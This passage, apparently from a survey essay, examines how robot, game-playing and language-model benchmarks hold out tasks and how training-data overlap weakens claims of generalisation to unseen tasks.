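Xiao and colleagues then tried to repair the weaknesses they had found. They took the 27 scenarios in which none of the 12 models had ever succeeded and divided them at random into 21 for training and six for testing, with no task or layout shared between the groups. They made 83 variants of the training scenarios by moving objects 1 to 5 cm to target spatial relations, building new combinations of two to four skills to target multi-step tasks, and rephrasing instructions to target wording. After fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations for each of the 104 original and modified training scenarios (5,200 in total), π0.5 gained 72.4 percentage points on the six test scenarios.

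The six tasks were held out, since the fine-tuning data contained no demonstrations of them. The researchers also retested the original and fine-tuned models from the same new starting positions, so the gain doesn't come from having selected scenarios whose scores were low by chance.

It is less clear that the tasks were still new in any strong sense. A task is out of distribution only relative to a particular set of training data, and that set now includes 5,200 demonstrations from the same simulator, covering the same six kinds of problem. The researchers made these demonstrations because models had failed at these problems. Judging how new the six scenarios still are would require comparing them with the new demonstrations instead of with LIBERO. Because the tasks were divided at random, some test tasks are likely to closely resemble training tasks. For example, a cup-and-drawer task in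 the test group may have a similar one in the training group. The tasks weren't new in Chollet's developer-aware sense, because the people who prepared the data already knew what kind of difficulty the test would pose.

Six scenarios are also weak evidence about six capabilities, since the reported gains of 83.0 points for spatial relations and 32.4 for multi-step tasks may each come from a single scenario.

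The experiment is more convincing as a check on how difficult the tasks are. It is close to training a second copy of the model on the held-out tasks, except that the copy trains on neighbouring tasks instead. π0.5's large improvement shows that the tasks were feasible and that a lack of suitable data explains much of the earlier failure.

It is sensible to use a benchmark to find and fix weaknesses, but a claim of generalisation then needs different test material. The other 243 scenarios could be used to check for wider improvement, though a benchmark built by other people would be better.

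### AGNOSTOS and the overlap with training tasks

AGNOSTOS sorts its test tasks into levels by how much they overlap with its 18 training tasks. Level 1 tasks share a kind of object or a motion with the training tasks, so a policy may succeed on them by reusing a familiar grasp or movement. Level 2 tasks share neither, so success on them is stronger evidence of generalisation, provided that the policy was trained only on those 18 tasks.

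The levels are valid only for models trained on just those 18 tasks. If a developer adds demonstrations of turning a tap, a Level 2 task that involves turning something moves to Level 1. A VLA's large-scale pretraining data may already include the relevant motion. A developer who reports a Level 2 score for such a model should say whether anyone reassigned the levels to account for that data.

A failure at either level doesn't show why the policy failed. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used AGNOSTOS to study whether policies fail because they rely on the wrong parts of the image. The method blurs random patches of a camera image and counts a patch as influential if blurring it changes the policy's next action a lot. The share of influential patches that lay on irrelevant things, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects, predicted how well policies generalised.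 In a cup-stacking task, for instance, failed attempts depended more on background, texture and shadows than successful ones did.

The measure works on recorded images, so a developer can use it before running a robot. It can't replace a held-out test, because a policy may base its actions on exactly the right cup and still be unable to make the movement the task requires.

### Ten tasks absent from the robot data

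Simulated benchmarks mostly recombine familiar objects and movements. Ye and colleagues went further by testing DreamZero, their video-predicting model, on ten new tasks with real two-armed robots. They define a task as a combination of a motion and a type of object. If the training data include folding a red shirt, folding a black one is a seen task, but folding socks is unseen because it requires a different motion. The ten tasks include ironing, painting with a brush, pulling a cart, shaking hands and untying shoelaces, and none of them appear in the team's own robot data, which total about 500 hours. The rooms and objects were also new.

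Across 80 rollouts on unseen tasks, DreamZero averaged 39.5% progress, compared with 16.3% for pretrained VLAs and less than 1% for VLAs without earlier robot training. Its results varied a lot between tasks, reaching 85.7% for taking a hat off a mannequin. On ten seen tasks, DreamZero averaged 62.2% and the best pretrained VLA 27.4%. The pretrained VLAs therefore had a smaller generalisation gap (11 points, compared with 23 for DreamZero), although they did worse on both sets of tasks.

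The comparison may put DreamZero at a disadvantage. The pretrained VLAs had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data, which Ye and colleagues note may have included some of the ten tasks. But DreamZero starts from a model trained on video from across the web, which very likely shows people ironing and shaking hands. So the tasks were held out from DreamZero's robot data but were probably not unseen. This weakens a claim that the model can do things it has never encountered, but not the narrower and more interesting claim that it can turn what it learned from video into robot movements.

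A follow-up experiment added short videos of nine of the ten tasks, without the motor commands, so those tasks were no longer held out. Progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with 12 minutes of video of people, and to 55.4% with 20 minutes of video of another robot. The standard errors were 7.6 points without the videos and about 10 with them, so either gain could be due to chance.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has higher figures on unseen tasks, but the two results can't be ranked because each model's developers chose their own tasks and scoring. Google's Gemini Robotics models can't be ranked against them either, since their results so far come mostly from private data and tasks. Real-robot research has no shared split comparable to LIBERO's.

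### Credit for part of a task

DreamZero's 39.5% is not a success rate. In partial-progress scoring, testers divide a task into stages and give credit for each completed stage. If attempt *i* completes *k*ᵢ of *K* stages, then over all attempts:

progress = mean of *k*ᵢ / *K*

success = share of attempts with *k*ᵢ = *K*

Ye and colleagues divide folding a shirt into five stages. If a robot stops after the second stage in all of ten attempts, its progress is 40% and its success rate is 0%.

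Partial credit is useful when nearly all attempts fail, because the success rate can't distinguish a policy that drops a shirt at the last fold from one that never touches it. For each task in its benchmark, X Square Robot reports the success rate, the mean progress and how often the robot completed each subtask. That seems the best practice, since readers can see where attempts end.

The danger is that a task's first stages may be easy. Ye and colleagues tested three policies on a one-armed robot, with two attempts at each of 20 tasks whose verbs did not appear in the training data.

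| Policy | Mean progress | Success rate | Successes in 40 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamZero | 49% | 22.5% | 9 |
| π0.5 | 33% | 7.5% | 3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 12.5% | 5 |

π0.5 is slightly ahead of GR00T on progress and behind it on success, and with three and five successes neither order means much. DreamZero leads on both measures, but someone who takes 49% for a success rate will believe that it completes more than twice as many new tasks as it does.

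According to Ye and colleagues, pretrained VLAs often reach for an object and try to grasp it whatever the instruction, and this accounts for their partial progress on tasks they don't complete. The VLAs' score of 16.3% on the ten new tasks could therefore reflect very little understanding of them. Testers could check this by running the same policy in the same scene with an unrelated instruction and scoring it by the same stages. Only progress above that level would be evidence that the policy was attempting the new task.

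### General vision-language models as robot policies

By late 2026, general-purpose models could control robot arms without robot demonstrations. In Tang and colleagues' set-up, the model receives camera images, the arm's position and an instruction. It reasons in text, then outputs the gripper's next position and orientation. Ordinary control software works out the joint angles and moves the arm, and the model gets new images.

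Without fine-tuning on LIBERO, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6% of rollouts at its highest reasoning effort and 49.3% at medium effort. π0.5 scored higher, at 96.9%, but it had demonstrations of every task in the test. LIBERO therefore tests transfer in models that were not fine-tuned on it, although it had stopped doing so for VLAs. However, LIBERO has been public since 2023, and outsiders can't check whether material from it reached Astra's training data.

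The Qwen model allows a cleaner test because Tang and colleagues controlled its robot training and measured its performance before and after. They first trained it on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites and held out Long. Success on Long rose from 0.4% to 39.0%, and to 53.2% once they added Long to the training data. Most of the final score on Long therefore came from training on other tasks, though these used the same simulator and robot arm.

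Transfer was weaker in settings less like the training data. After training only on LIBERO, the model's score for picking up objects with a two-armed robot in another simulator rose from 10.7% to 39.9%. Its score for aligning blocks rose from 13.0% to 17.0%, which could be chance. On RoboLab-120, a third simulated benchmark with 120 tasks, its score rose from 5.4% to 22.1% overall, but only from 1.2% to 3.5% on the most complex tasks.

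The final version of the model succeeded in 18 of 30 real-world trials on a two-armed robot that it had never controlled, while the untrained model succeeded in none. The final version had just been trained in simulation on the same two tasks, picking up objects and aligning blocks, so its successes show transfer to a new robot and to the real world, but not to new tasks. The version trained only on LIBERO had practised neither task and succeeded in seven trials, which is better evidence about new tasks.

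Tang and colleagues suggest that their model does well on changed tasks because it keeps the original model's ability to interpret an instruction and a scene, and only has to learn how to act on them. Success on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when reasoning effort was set to low. Reasoning takes about four seconds per move even on very fast hardware, and the arm stands still during that time, so the method works for blocks on a table but not for a rolling ball. The control software also helps by handling each robot's joints, so moving to a new arm requires less of this model than of a policy that outputs joint commands itself.

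### What simulated and real tests each miss

Simulation makes large tests practical. If each attempt and reset took two minutes, VLA-GAUGE's 13,500 rollouts would keep one real robot busy for 450 hours per model. DreamZero's averages rest on 80 rollouts, few enough that confidence intervals matter a great deal. A simulator can also give every model exactly the same starting positions and check success using the exact state of every object. But X Square Robot points out that this repeatability lets developers tune a policy to fixed random seeds or memorise particular scenes.

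How well simulated scores predict real ones depends on the simulator. X Square Robot matched its simulated robots to the real machines in appearance and movement and found a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores. Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their tasks on a real robot under seven conditions and found a correlation of 0.7 (R² = 0.49). Agreement was better when they expressed each score as a share of the score under normal conditions, with simulation and reality differing by 12.3 percentage points on average. So a simulator may show reasonably well which changes hurt a policy even if it predicts the policy's success rate poorly. Morgan and colleagues tested only one policy, and only on trained tasks, so their results don't establish that simulated scores on held-out tasks carry over to real robots.

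A simulator's physics limits which tasks a designer can hold out. Colosseum V2 simulates only rigid bodies, so it can't include ironing or untying shoelaces, two of DreamZero's new tasks. It also doesn't fully capture friction, flexibility or the feel of contact. This matters for generalisation because VLAs have done worst on new motions, and many everyday motions involve soft objects. Tasks within one simulator also share its graphics, its arm and often its objects, so a held-out task there is more familiar than the same task would be in a real kitchen.

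Tests on real robots include all of the physics, but they are slow and hard to repeat, because lighting changes during the day and it is difficult to put a mug back in exactly the same place. Ye and colleagues kept object positions the same for all policies in the one-armed tests, and in some other tests they overlaid a reference image on the camera view to restore the starting scene. These measures make comparisons within one laboratory fairer, but they don't help another laboratory reproduce the comparison with a different robot, table and set of objects.

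## Holding out games and game-like environments

Games let a tester hold out much more than a pairing of object and goal. A commercial game has its own rules, controls, graphics and aims, and developers can leave all of these out of training. Game researchers trained and tested agents on the same games for years before they began holding some out.

### From the same games to new levels

The Atari suite, released in 2013 as the Arcade Learning Environment, lets a program play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 console. In the usual protocol, an agent practises a game for millions of frames and then receives a score on the same game. For its 2015 deep Q-network results, DeepMind trained a separate network on each of 49 games. High scores across the suite therefore show that a learning method works on many different games, but they are little evidence of how well an agent would play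 a game it has never played.

A high score on an Atari game may not be evidence that an agent can handle new situations, even in the same game. The original Atari suite was deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always led to the same result, and an agent could do well by memorising a sequence. Later versions repeat the agent's previous action at random moments, which defeats simple memorisation but leaves the game the same. Luo and colleagues point to experiments with game modes, which are variants of one game with different rewards, opponents or rules. Even such a small change could make a trained policy fail. "Multi-Game Decision Transformers" (2022) held out whole games. It trained one network on 41 Atari games and tested it on five others, but only after fine-tuning it on those five.

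OpenAI's Procgen, from 2019, holds out levels within each of its 16 simple games. Agents train on levels generated from a fixed list of random seeds, then play levels drawn from the full range of seeds. The seed determines features such as the layout and the positions of enemies. Its creators, Karl Cobbe and colleagues, trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted to small sets in almost every game, so an agent that scores well on 100 training levels may have learned little that helps it on new ones. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before their scores on new levels caught up with their training scores.

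The number of levels needed depends on the model and the games. In *Witness* (2026), a study of interactive puzzle games, models trained on one fixed set of levels per game. Their gains carried over to held-out levels with the same rules, and the performance gap between training and held-out levels didn't grow during training. Holding out levels is therefore a weak test for models like these, and the researchers concluded that they didn't need more levels and should vary the rules instead.

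### Generated tasks in XLand

XLand, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, generates goals as well as levels. An XLand task consists of a 3D landscape, a goal for each player and a choice of other players. The generator builds goals from simple relations, such as holding a purple cube, standing near a yellow sphere or seeing an opponent, and can combine these into a vast number of games. DeepMind reserved some generated games for testing and added hand-designed ones, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. In the terms of Kirk and colleagues' survey, a held-out XLand game is mostly a recombination, because its objects, relations and controls all occur in training.

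For AdA (Adaptive Agent, 2023), DeepMind added hidden rules to XLand. Two objects could turn into a third when they touched, and the agent had to find this out by experiment if the goal required the third object. AdA gets several trials at the same task and keeps its memory between them, while its weights stay fixed. On held-out tasks its score rose from trial to trial, and on a set of hand-designed tasks it adapted about as quickly as human players. This is good evidence of learning during the test, since AdA had no information at the start of the first trial about which rules applied. But all the test tasks had the same physics, kinds of object and controls as the training tasks, so the results don't show how AdA would do in a game from outside XLand.

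### Three tests on unseen commercial games

Several recent models play games that their developers did not make. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version of the Gemini model that follows instructions in 3D games, using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) presents a model with the same kind of controls. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that turns a single screen image into gamepad actions and takes no instructions.

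| | SIMA 2 | Game-TARS | NitroGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training games | 7 commercial games, 3 research environments | More than 500 games | More than 1,000 games, 40,000 hours of video |
| Held-out games with scores | ASKA; Minecraft | Four browser games; the shooter VizDoom; the 3D simulator MiniWorld | One game at a time, tried with two games |
| Closest training material | Valheim, like ASKA a Viking survival game; Gemini's general knowledge of Minecraft | Other games from a wide range of genres | Many action role-playing games; fewer games like the other test game |
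| Help before the test | None beyond the instruction | For the browser games, basic rules and a list of controls | Fine-tuning on the held-out game |
| Measure | Success on set tasks | Times, levels, points or rewards | Task completion, compared with the same network trained from scratch |

ASKA was a careful choice because it only became available in June 2024, so Gemini had less chance to learn about it from the web. Its gameplay is less new, since players gather wood, craft tools, build and fight, and the SIMA Team notes that the training games involve many of the same skills. Minecraft's blocky world looks unlike the training games, and the game was held out from the gameplay data, but it wasn't unseen because the web is full of material about it. The team included it partly to test whether SIMA 2 could use what Gemini had already learned.

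SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by "over 10%", presumably meaning percentage points, in both Minecraft and ASKA. It completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft task categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. Each task had 15 different starts, so if one success is enough for a category to count, SIMA 2's success rate in Minecraft could be anywhere from 3.5% to 52%. People new to the games also found the tasks hard, succeeding on roughly 19% of a subset of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a subset of the ASKA tasks.

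Skill at acting in games seems to come from the gameplay training. Gemini models without it succeeded on only 3.2% to 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments, even after the team put considerable effort into the prompts.

The team also tried SIMA 2 on The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool that has no counterpart in the training games. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes and worked out from the on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the tool. A person gave it instructions throughout, so the result shows that it can carry out steps in an unfamiliar game, but not that it can decide what to do next. In a later experiment, the team trained SIMA 2 on its own attempts in ASKA, which makes ASKA a training game for that version.

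ByteDance's browser-game tests are short. Jump-Only is scored by levels completed in 20 seconds, Temple Run by points earned in 20 seconds, and Race by the time taken to reach the first checkpoint. A good result shows that the model adapts quickly to new controls and graphics, which counts as transfer, but it is little evidence of whether the model can learn rules that take a player ten minutes to discover.

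Game-TARS did better than newcomers in Jump-Only and Airplane Flying, but the comparison is between the model's best of at least five runs and the best score among at least four people. Reporting the best run makes an unreliable policy look better than it is, since one that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The game also paused while the model was computing.

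*Game-TARS* lists Minecraft among "unseen 3D virtual environments" in one caption, but its description of the experiments says that the model trained on a large amount of Minecraft data. The model's Minecraft success rates, between 55% and 72% depending on the type of task, are therefore at most evidence about new tasks in a game it trained on. Luo and colleagues make this distinction clearly for Gamer, a model that trained on the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. Its success rates on two held-out side quests rose to 80.0% and 83.6% after reinforcement learning, which they count as generalisation to new tasks in a familiar game.

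### A 52% improvement on what?

NitroGen's best-known result is an improvement of up to 52% on unseen games. Magne and colleagues pretrained the model on everything except one game, fine-tuned it on a limited amount of data from that game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch with the same data and compute budget. This is a sound way to test whether pretraining helps, but the result isn't zero-shot because fine-tuning had made the game in-distribution before the test.

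The 52% figure is also the highest of several. It is the improvement on combat tasks in a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of data from that game. The improvement was 25% on navigation tasks in the same game and 5% on tasks specific to that game. The other test game was an isometric roguelike, which players see from above at an angle, with new levels generated for each attempt. The improvement averaged 10% in the roguelike and 25% in the role-playing game over different amounts of data.

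All these percentages are relative improvements:

relative improvement = (score with pretraining − score from scratch) / score from scratch

The same relative improvement can describe very different models, as these made-up scores show.

| From scratch | With pretraining | Relative improvement | Extra successes in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 3.8% | 52% | 1 |
| 25% | 38% | 52% | 13 |
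| 60% | 91% | 52% | 31 |

A model in the top row still fails almost every time, and its extra success could easily be luck, while a model in the bottom row has become useful. Relative improvement can also understate progress, because a rise from 90% to 99% is only a 10% improvement but removes nine tenths of the failures. Magne and colleagues plot the completion rates they used to calculate their percentages, and anyone who quotes the 52% should quote those rates too.

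NitroGen also plays ten games without fine-tuning, with five attempts at each of three tasks per game. The version tested this way had been trained on the full dataset. Magne and colleagues illustrate zero-shot generalisation here with games that generate new levels for each playthrough, so this is closer to Procgen's kind of test than to a test on an unseen game.

### What carries over between games

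NitroGen's results suggest that pretraining helps most with what games have in common. Combat and movement work similarly in many action games, and action role-playing games make up 34.9% of NitroGen's training hours. Magne and colleagues think the roguelike gained less from pretraining because its style and mechanics are rarer in the data.

A controlled study that Luo and colleagues summarise fits this pattern. It varied the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model across 120 configurations. More variety improved transfer to related worlds but did little for distant ones. Early in training, models improved in almost all worlds, apparently because they were learning to use the interface. Later gains were limited to the training worlds and closely related ones. Success in a new game may therefore show only that the model can use a keyboard and mouse, so testers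 should include some tasks that depend on the new game's own rules.

Pretraining can also help in ways that a zero-shot test misses. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) studies world models, networks that predict what the screen will show after an action. The researchers pretrained nine of them on 2 to 20 games and adapted each to five held-out games, using 1,000 recorded steps of human play. The share of screens that an adapted model predicted exactly rose from 26.8% with 2 training games to 35.3% with 20. Before adaptation, no model predicted more than 3% of screens correctly, so a zero-shot test would have missed nearly all of this benefit. With similar amounts of data, pretraining on two recordings from each of 20 games led to 34.0%, while pretraining on all the recordings from 4 games led to 29.2%, so variety seems to matter more than volume. The figures come from a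 single pretraining seed. The researchers had also looked at the five games while developing their adaptation method, so the games weren't new in Chollet's developer-aware sense.

A badly chosen threshold can also hide transfer. In another study described by Luo and colleagues, a small model learned from rule-based programs that played two or three browser games, then played two unseen games. On the first task in each unseen game, it succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, compared with 19 and 12 for the best other methods. On the second task, every method scored 0 of 30 because the target was beyond the test's 100-step limit. Progress scores still separated the methods in one of the two games, with 39.4% for the model and 24.3% for the best alternative.

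### Popular games in new code

General-purpose models are hard to test on unseen games, as SIMA 2's Minecraft tasks already showed, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models have been trained on, and the training data almost certainly includes any famous game. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 34 browser games, including 2048, Pac-Man and a Minecraft clone. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but the number of games doesn't make it a test on unseen ones.

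*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds popular games instead of using the originals. The researchers started from about 7,500 titles in the charts of Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, and kept well-rated games that a person can play within a few minutes and that need little specialist knowledge. A language model wrote a simplified version of each in JavaScript, automated tests checked it for bugs, and the researchers then played it and asked for corrections, on average 4.7 times. Each game took about half an hour to make. The first collection has 100 games, ten of them public.

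AI GameStore's games have new code but are adapted from existing games. Participants rated the mechanics of an adapted game and its source as very similar, at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. A model may therefore know from its training data how such a game works, and it also gets a written description. This makes AI GameStore a weaker test of how models handle novel games. Familiarity doesn't explain poor results, though, since it should make the games easier.

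Ying and colleagues had 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes per game. They gave seven models the same amount of game time, pausing the game every second so the model could choose its next moves. The best model scored about 8% of the human median (geometric mean over all games). The models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games, and between 10% and 30% on most of the others. They had most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out hidden rules. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, because the models did about as badly on games where timing hardly matters. All seven models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

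Ying and colleagues can keep adding games, and they had two players invent new rules for 30 of the existing ones. In one variant, a cat that patrols a single platform in the original chases the player's character, a mouse, through the whole level but notices only what is in its line of sight. These variants, which the published scores don't include, would test novelty better than the base games because knowing the original is no longer enough to play well.

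### How ARC-AGI-3 makes its games new

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, set up its own game studio to make games unlike any a model has encountered. Players get no instructions or goal and have at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo command and a click on a grid cell. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the rules the games must follow.

The games may draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic ideas that people have without schooling. These include the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or have holes, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go", so a model can't use broad knowledge of the world to make up for failing to learn the game.

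A second set of checks guards against winning by luck. The designers let a program press buttons at random for up to 1,000,000 steps and require that it never completes a level after the first. They also map a level as a graph, with game states as nodes and actions as edges, to estimate how often random play would win. The limit is once in 10,000 attempts. The estimate for the first level of ls20, a public game, is 1 in 355, but the designers tolerate some lucky wins on first levels because these serve as tutorials. The risk was real in a 2025 preview competition, where the two best entries mostly searched through possible actions in the hope of finding a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%.

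To check that the games differ from each other, the designers compare the lengths of programs that solve them. Let |A| and |B| be the lengths of separate solutions to two games, and |AB| the length of a single program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

|AB| ≤ ½ (|A| + |B|)

Suppose the solution to one game takes 200 lines and the solution to another takes 240. If a 210-line program can solve both, the games must share most of their logic. If the joint program needs 400 lines, they share little.

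This test is lenient. In the example, the joint program is shorter than the 240-line solution to the second game, which is possible only because that solution was longer than necessary. If both separate solutions are as short as possible, the joint program can't be shorter than the longer one, which makes up at least half of their combined length. The test would then reject a pair only if the same program is the shortest solution to both games. In practice, people don't write the shortest possible programs, so the test will reject somewhat more than exact duplicates, but two games can pass it and still have a lot in common. It also compares ARC-AGI-3 games only with each other. The designers require them to differ from existing video games too, which is a matter of judgement.

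Finally, ten people try each game, and at least two must complete it the first time they encounter it. Without this check, every model might fail a game only because it is badly designed.

### Why most of the games are secret

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games show people what the benchmark is like. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks because the models run on the companies' computers. It keeps the fully private games for its competition and shares them with very few partners, so a leak from the semi-private set wouldn't spoil the competition.

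The foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, much as a robot policy could pass a LIBERO task with a memorised motion. Even without replay, developers can study the public games and tailor the harness to them. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports public-set scores of 58.7% and 99.2% for the same model in two harnesses.

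Keeping games private isn't enough if they closely resemble the public ones, because developers could generate thousands of similar games and train on those. The foundation believes this has happened with its earlier puzzles, so it made the private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics. Ying and colleagues took a different approach with AI GameStore, whose ten public games are similar in difficulty to the full set. Developers can use them to estimate how a model would do on the private games, but also to prepare for those games. The foundation's choice seems better for testing generalisation, though outsiders have to trust its description of games they can't inspect.

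### Are abstract puzzles too narrow a sample?

Ying and colleagues argue that tests of general ability should draw on the games that people invent for each other, because such games exercise the skills people need in life. A sample from all possible games would consist mostly of games that nobody would want to build or play. This general argument applies to ARC-AGI-3, because one studio made all 135 of its games in one format, with no language and no everyday objects. A model could become very good at finding the hidden rules of coloured grids and still be unable to bargain with another player or follow a story.

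ARC-AGI-3's designers answer mainly that they want to measure the "residual gap" between people and AI, meaning what people can still learn easily and models can't. They don't present the games as a representative sample of human activities, and they expect to need new benchmarks as the gap changes. Leaving out language and culture makes sense for this purpose, because models already know a great deal about them.

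This answer works well for low scores but less well for high ones. At the release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on games that members of the public had solved without preparation, so models clearly lacked something, however unusual the games were. High scores have since become the more pressing case, now that GPT-6 Astra has scored 62.7% in a standard harness, as of September. A high score on the private games is strong evidence that a model can learn new rules in this format, but it isn't evidence about skills that the designers deliberately left out.

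AI GameStore doesn't fill the gap yet. Its 100 games are short, casual and playable with a few keys, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that these games cover only a small part of the range of human games. The two benchmarks leave out different things, so a developer who claims broad generalisation could report a separate score for each.

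## Holding out language tasks and checking what a model has seen

Language models train on so much text that a task held out of one stage of training may still have appeared in another. In 2021 and 2022, three research teams left whole kinds of task out of the last stage of a model's training and then tested the model on them. Their way of choosing what to leave out is still useful, but their scores are weaker evidence of generalisation to unseen tasks than they first appeared.

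### Removing every task of one kind

All three teams used instruction tuning, which trains a language model further on many tasks written as instructions with correct answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a pretrained Google model with 137 billion weights. They took 62 public datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each and sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment and natural language inference. They named the tuned model FLAN.

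In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For "The dog is asleep on the sofa" followed by "The dog is chasing a ball", the correct answer is that they contradict each other. Wei and colleagues held this task out in four steps.

1. They removed every language-inference dataset from the instruction data.
2. They removed the paraphrase cluster too, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is very similar to deciding whether one follows from the other.
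3. They tuned the model on the ten remaining clusters.
4. They gave it language-inference questions with an instruction and a list of possible answers, but no examples.

On the first round of ANLI, a hard set of such questions, the model scored 39.6% before instruction tuning and 47.7% after, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Holding out a single dataset would have been a much weaker test. With ANLI held out but SNLI, another language-inference dataset, left in, the model would have trained on up to 30,000 examples of the same judgement. Only the sentences would have been new, as when a robot repeats a demonstrated task with the mug in a different position.

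Wei and colleagues tuned another model for each further cluster, leaving that cluster out of the tuning data. FLAN's scores therefore come from several models tuned by the same method, and they are evidence about that method. A model tuned on all 12 clusters, which most users would want, has no held-out cluster to test it on.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by holding out four kinds of task when training one model, T0. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a far larger collection of tasks.

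| | FLAN | T0 | Super-NaturalInstructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | 62 datasets in 12 clusters | 62 datasets in 12 kinds of task | 1,616 tasks of 76 types |
| Held out | One cluster at a time | Language inference, coreference (what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, word senses | 12 types, with 154 tasks |
| Also removed | Clusters similar to the test cluster | Datasets that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3, its 2020 language model | Training tasks built from the same dataset as a test task |
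| Help in the main test | An instruction | An instruction | A definition and two worked examples |

Wei and colleagues admit that deciding where one cluster ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement. They treat common sense as a cluster, but Sanh and colleagues don't, because datasets with that label range from grade-school science to American cultural norms. Sanh and colleagues held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to language inference.

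Super-NaturalInstructions removes training tasks that share a source dataset with a test task, an overlap that holding out clusters of similar tasks can miss. For example, one contributor might turn a dataset of passages, questions and answers into a question-answering task, while another uses it for a task of writing questions about a passage. These are different types of task, but a model trained on one has already seen the text used in the other. After these removals, 757 English training tasks remained.

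Their model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 out of 100 on the 119 held-out English tasks. The score measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. A program that copies an example output from the prompt scores 28.5. Wang and colleagues also trained a model of the same size directly on the 119 tasks, with up to 1,000 examples of each, and it scored 74.3. So roughly 12 points of Tk-Instruct's shortfall from 100 come from not having trained on these tasks. The remaining 26 come from the difficulty of the tasks or from the measure itself, since a correct answer in different words loses points.

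### What pretraining on web text undid

These splits are now mostly of historical interest because the researchers held the tasks out of instruction tuning but not pretraining. FLAN's starting model had already trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues call a dataset unseen when instruction tuning included nothing from its cluster. That makes the task held out, but the model may still have seen it in pretraining.

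Sanh and colleagues note in their introduction that many websites consist of trivia questions with answers, which is exactly the material a developer would collect to train a model to answer questions from memory. They think pretraining text probably contains other common language tasks in an equally explicit form.

Task contamination occurs when the training data contain other examples of the task being tested. The test is then no longer zero-shot, even if none of its questions have leaked. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish this from the more familiar problem of test questions and their answers getting into the training data.

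The FLAN result is still evidence of transfer from the tasks in the instruction data to ANLI. The model scored eight points higher on ANLI after instruction tuning than before, and both versions had the same pretraining. But instruction tuning may have helped by teaching the model to apply something it had already learned in pretraining, so the result doesn't show that the model can do a kind of task it has never seen.

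With commercial models, outsiders often can't establish even what developers held out. Wang and colleagues compared Tk-Instruct with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 52.1, and noted that they couldn't tell whether InstructGPT's private training data overlapped with their test tasks. Any overlap would probably have helped InstructGPT, so the possibility doesn't weaken Tk-Instruct's lead, but it means 52.1 can't be treated as a score on unseen tasks.

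### Held-out environments for software agents

A designer can hold out the environment when testing agents that operate websites or other software. Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, has separate test sets for new tasks on websites from the training data, new websites in familiar domains, and domains absent from the training data. Booking a flight on another airline's website mainly tests whether an agent can handle a new layout, while a website from a held-out domain may also require it to pursue an unfamiliar goal.

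*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) covers a wider range of environments. Its agents train on 1,535 tasks in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and are tested on material from 12 groups of benchmarks. Three groups are versions of Terminal-Bench, where the environment is held-in, meaning that the agent has trained in that kind of environment and only the tasks are new. Two others come from τ²-bench, in which the agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. Improvement on the airline tasks would be better evidence of generalisation than equal improvement on Terminal-Bench, so averaging the two would hide the more informative result.

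However, the airline is held out only from those 1,535 tasks. The developers of the underlying language model may have trained it on a lot of customer service.

### Searching the training data for overlap

The most direct check is to look for the test tasks in the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* searched for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. It compared every training task with 3,251 test instances, about five million pairs in total, using the full task instructions.

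This is more thorough than a search for exact text alone. It compares instructions, however, so it could miss the overlap between two tasks that are worded differently but require nearly the same commands. It also covers only the data these developers added, not the pretraining data of the model they started from.

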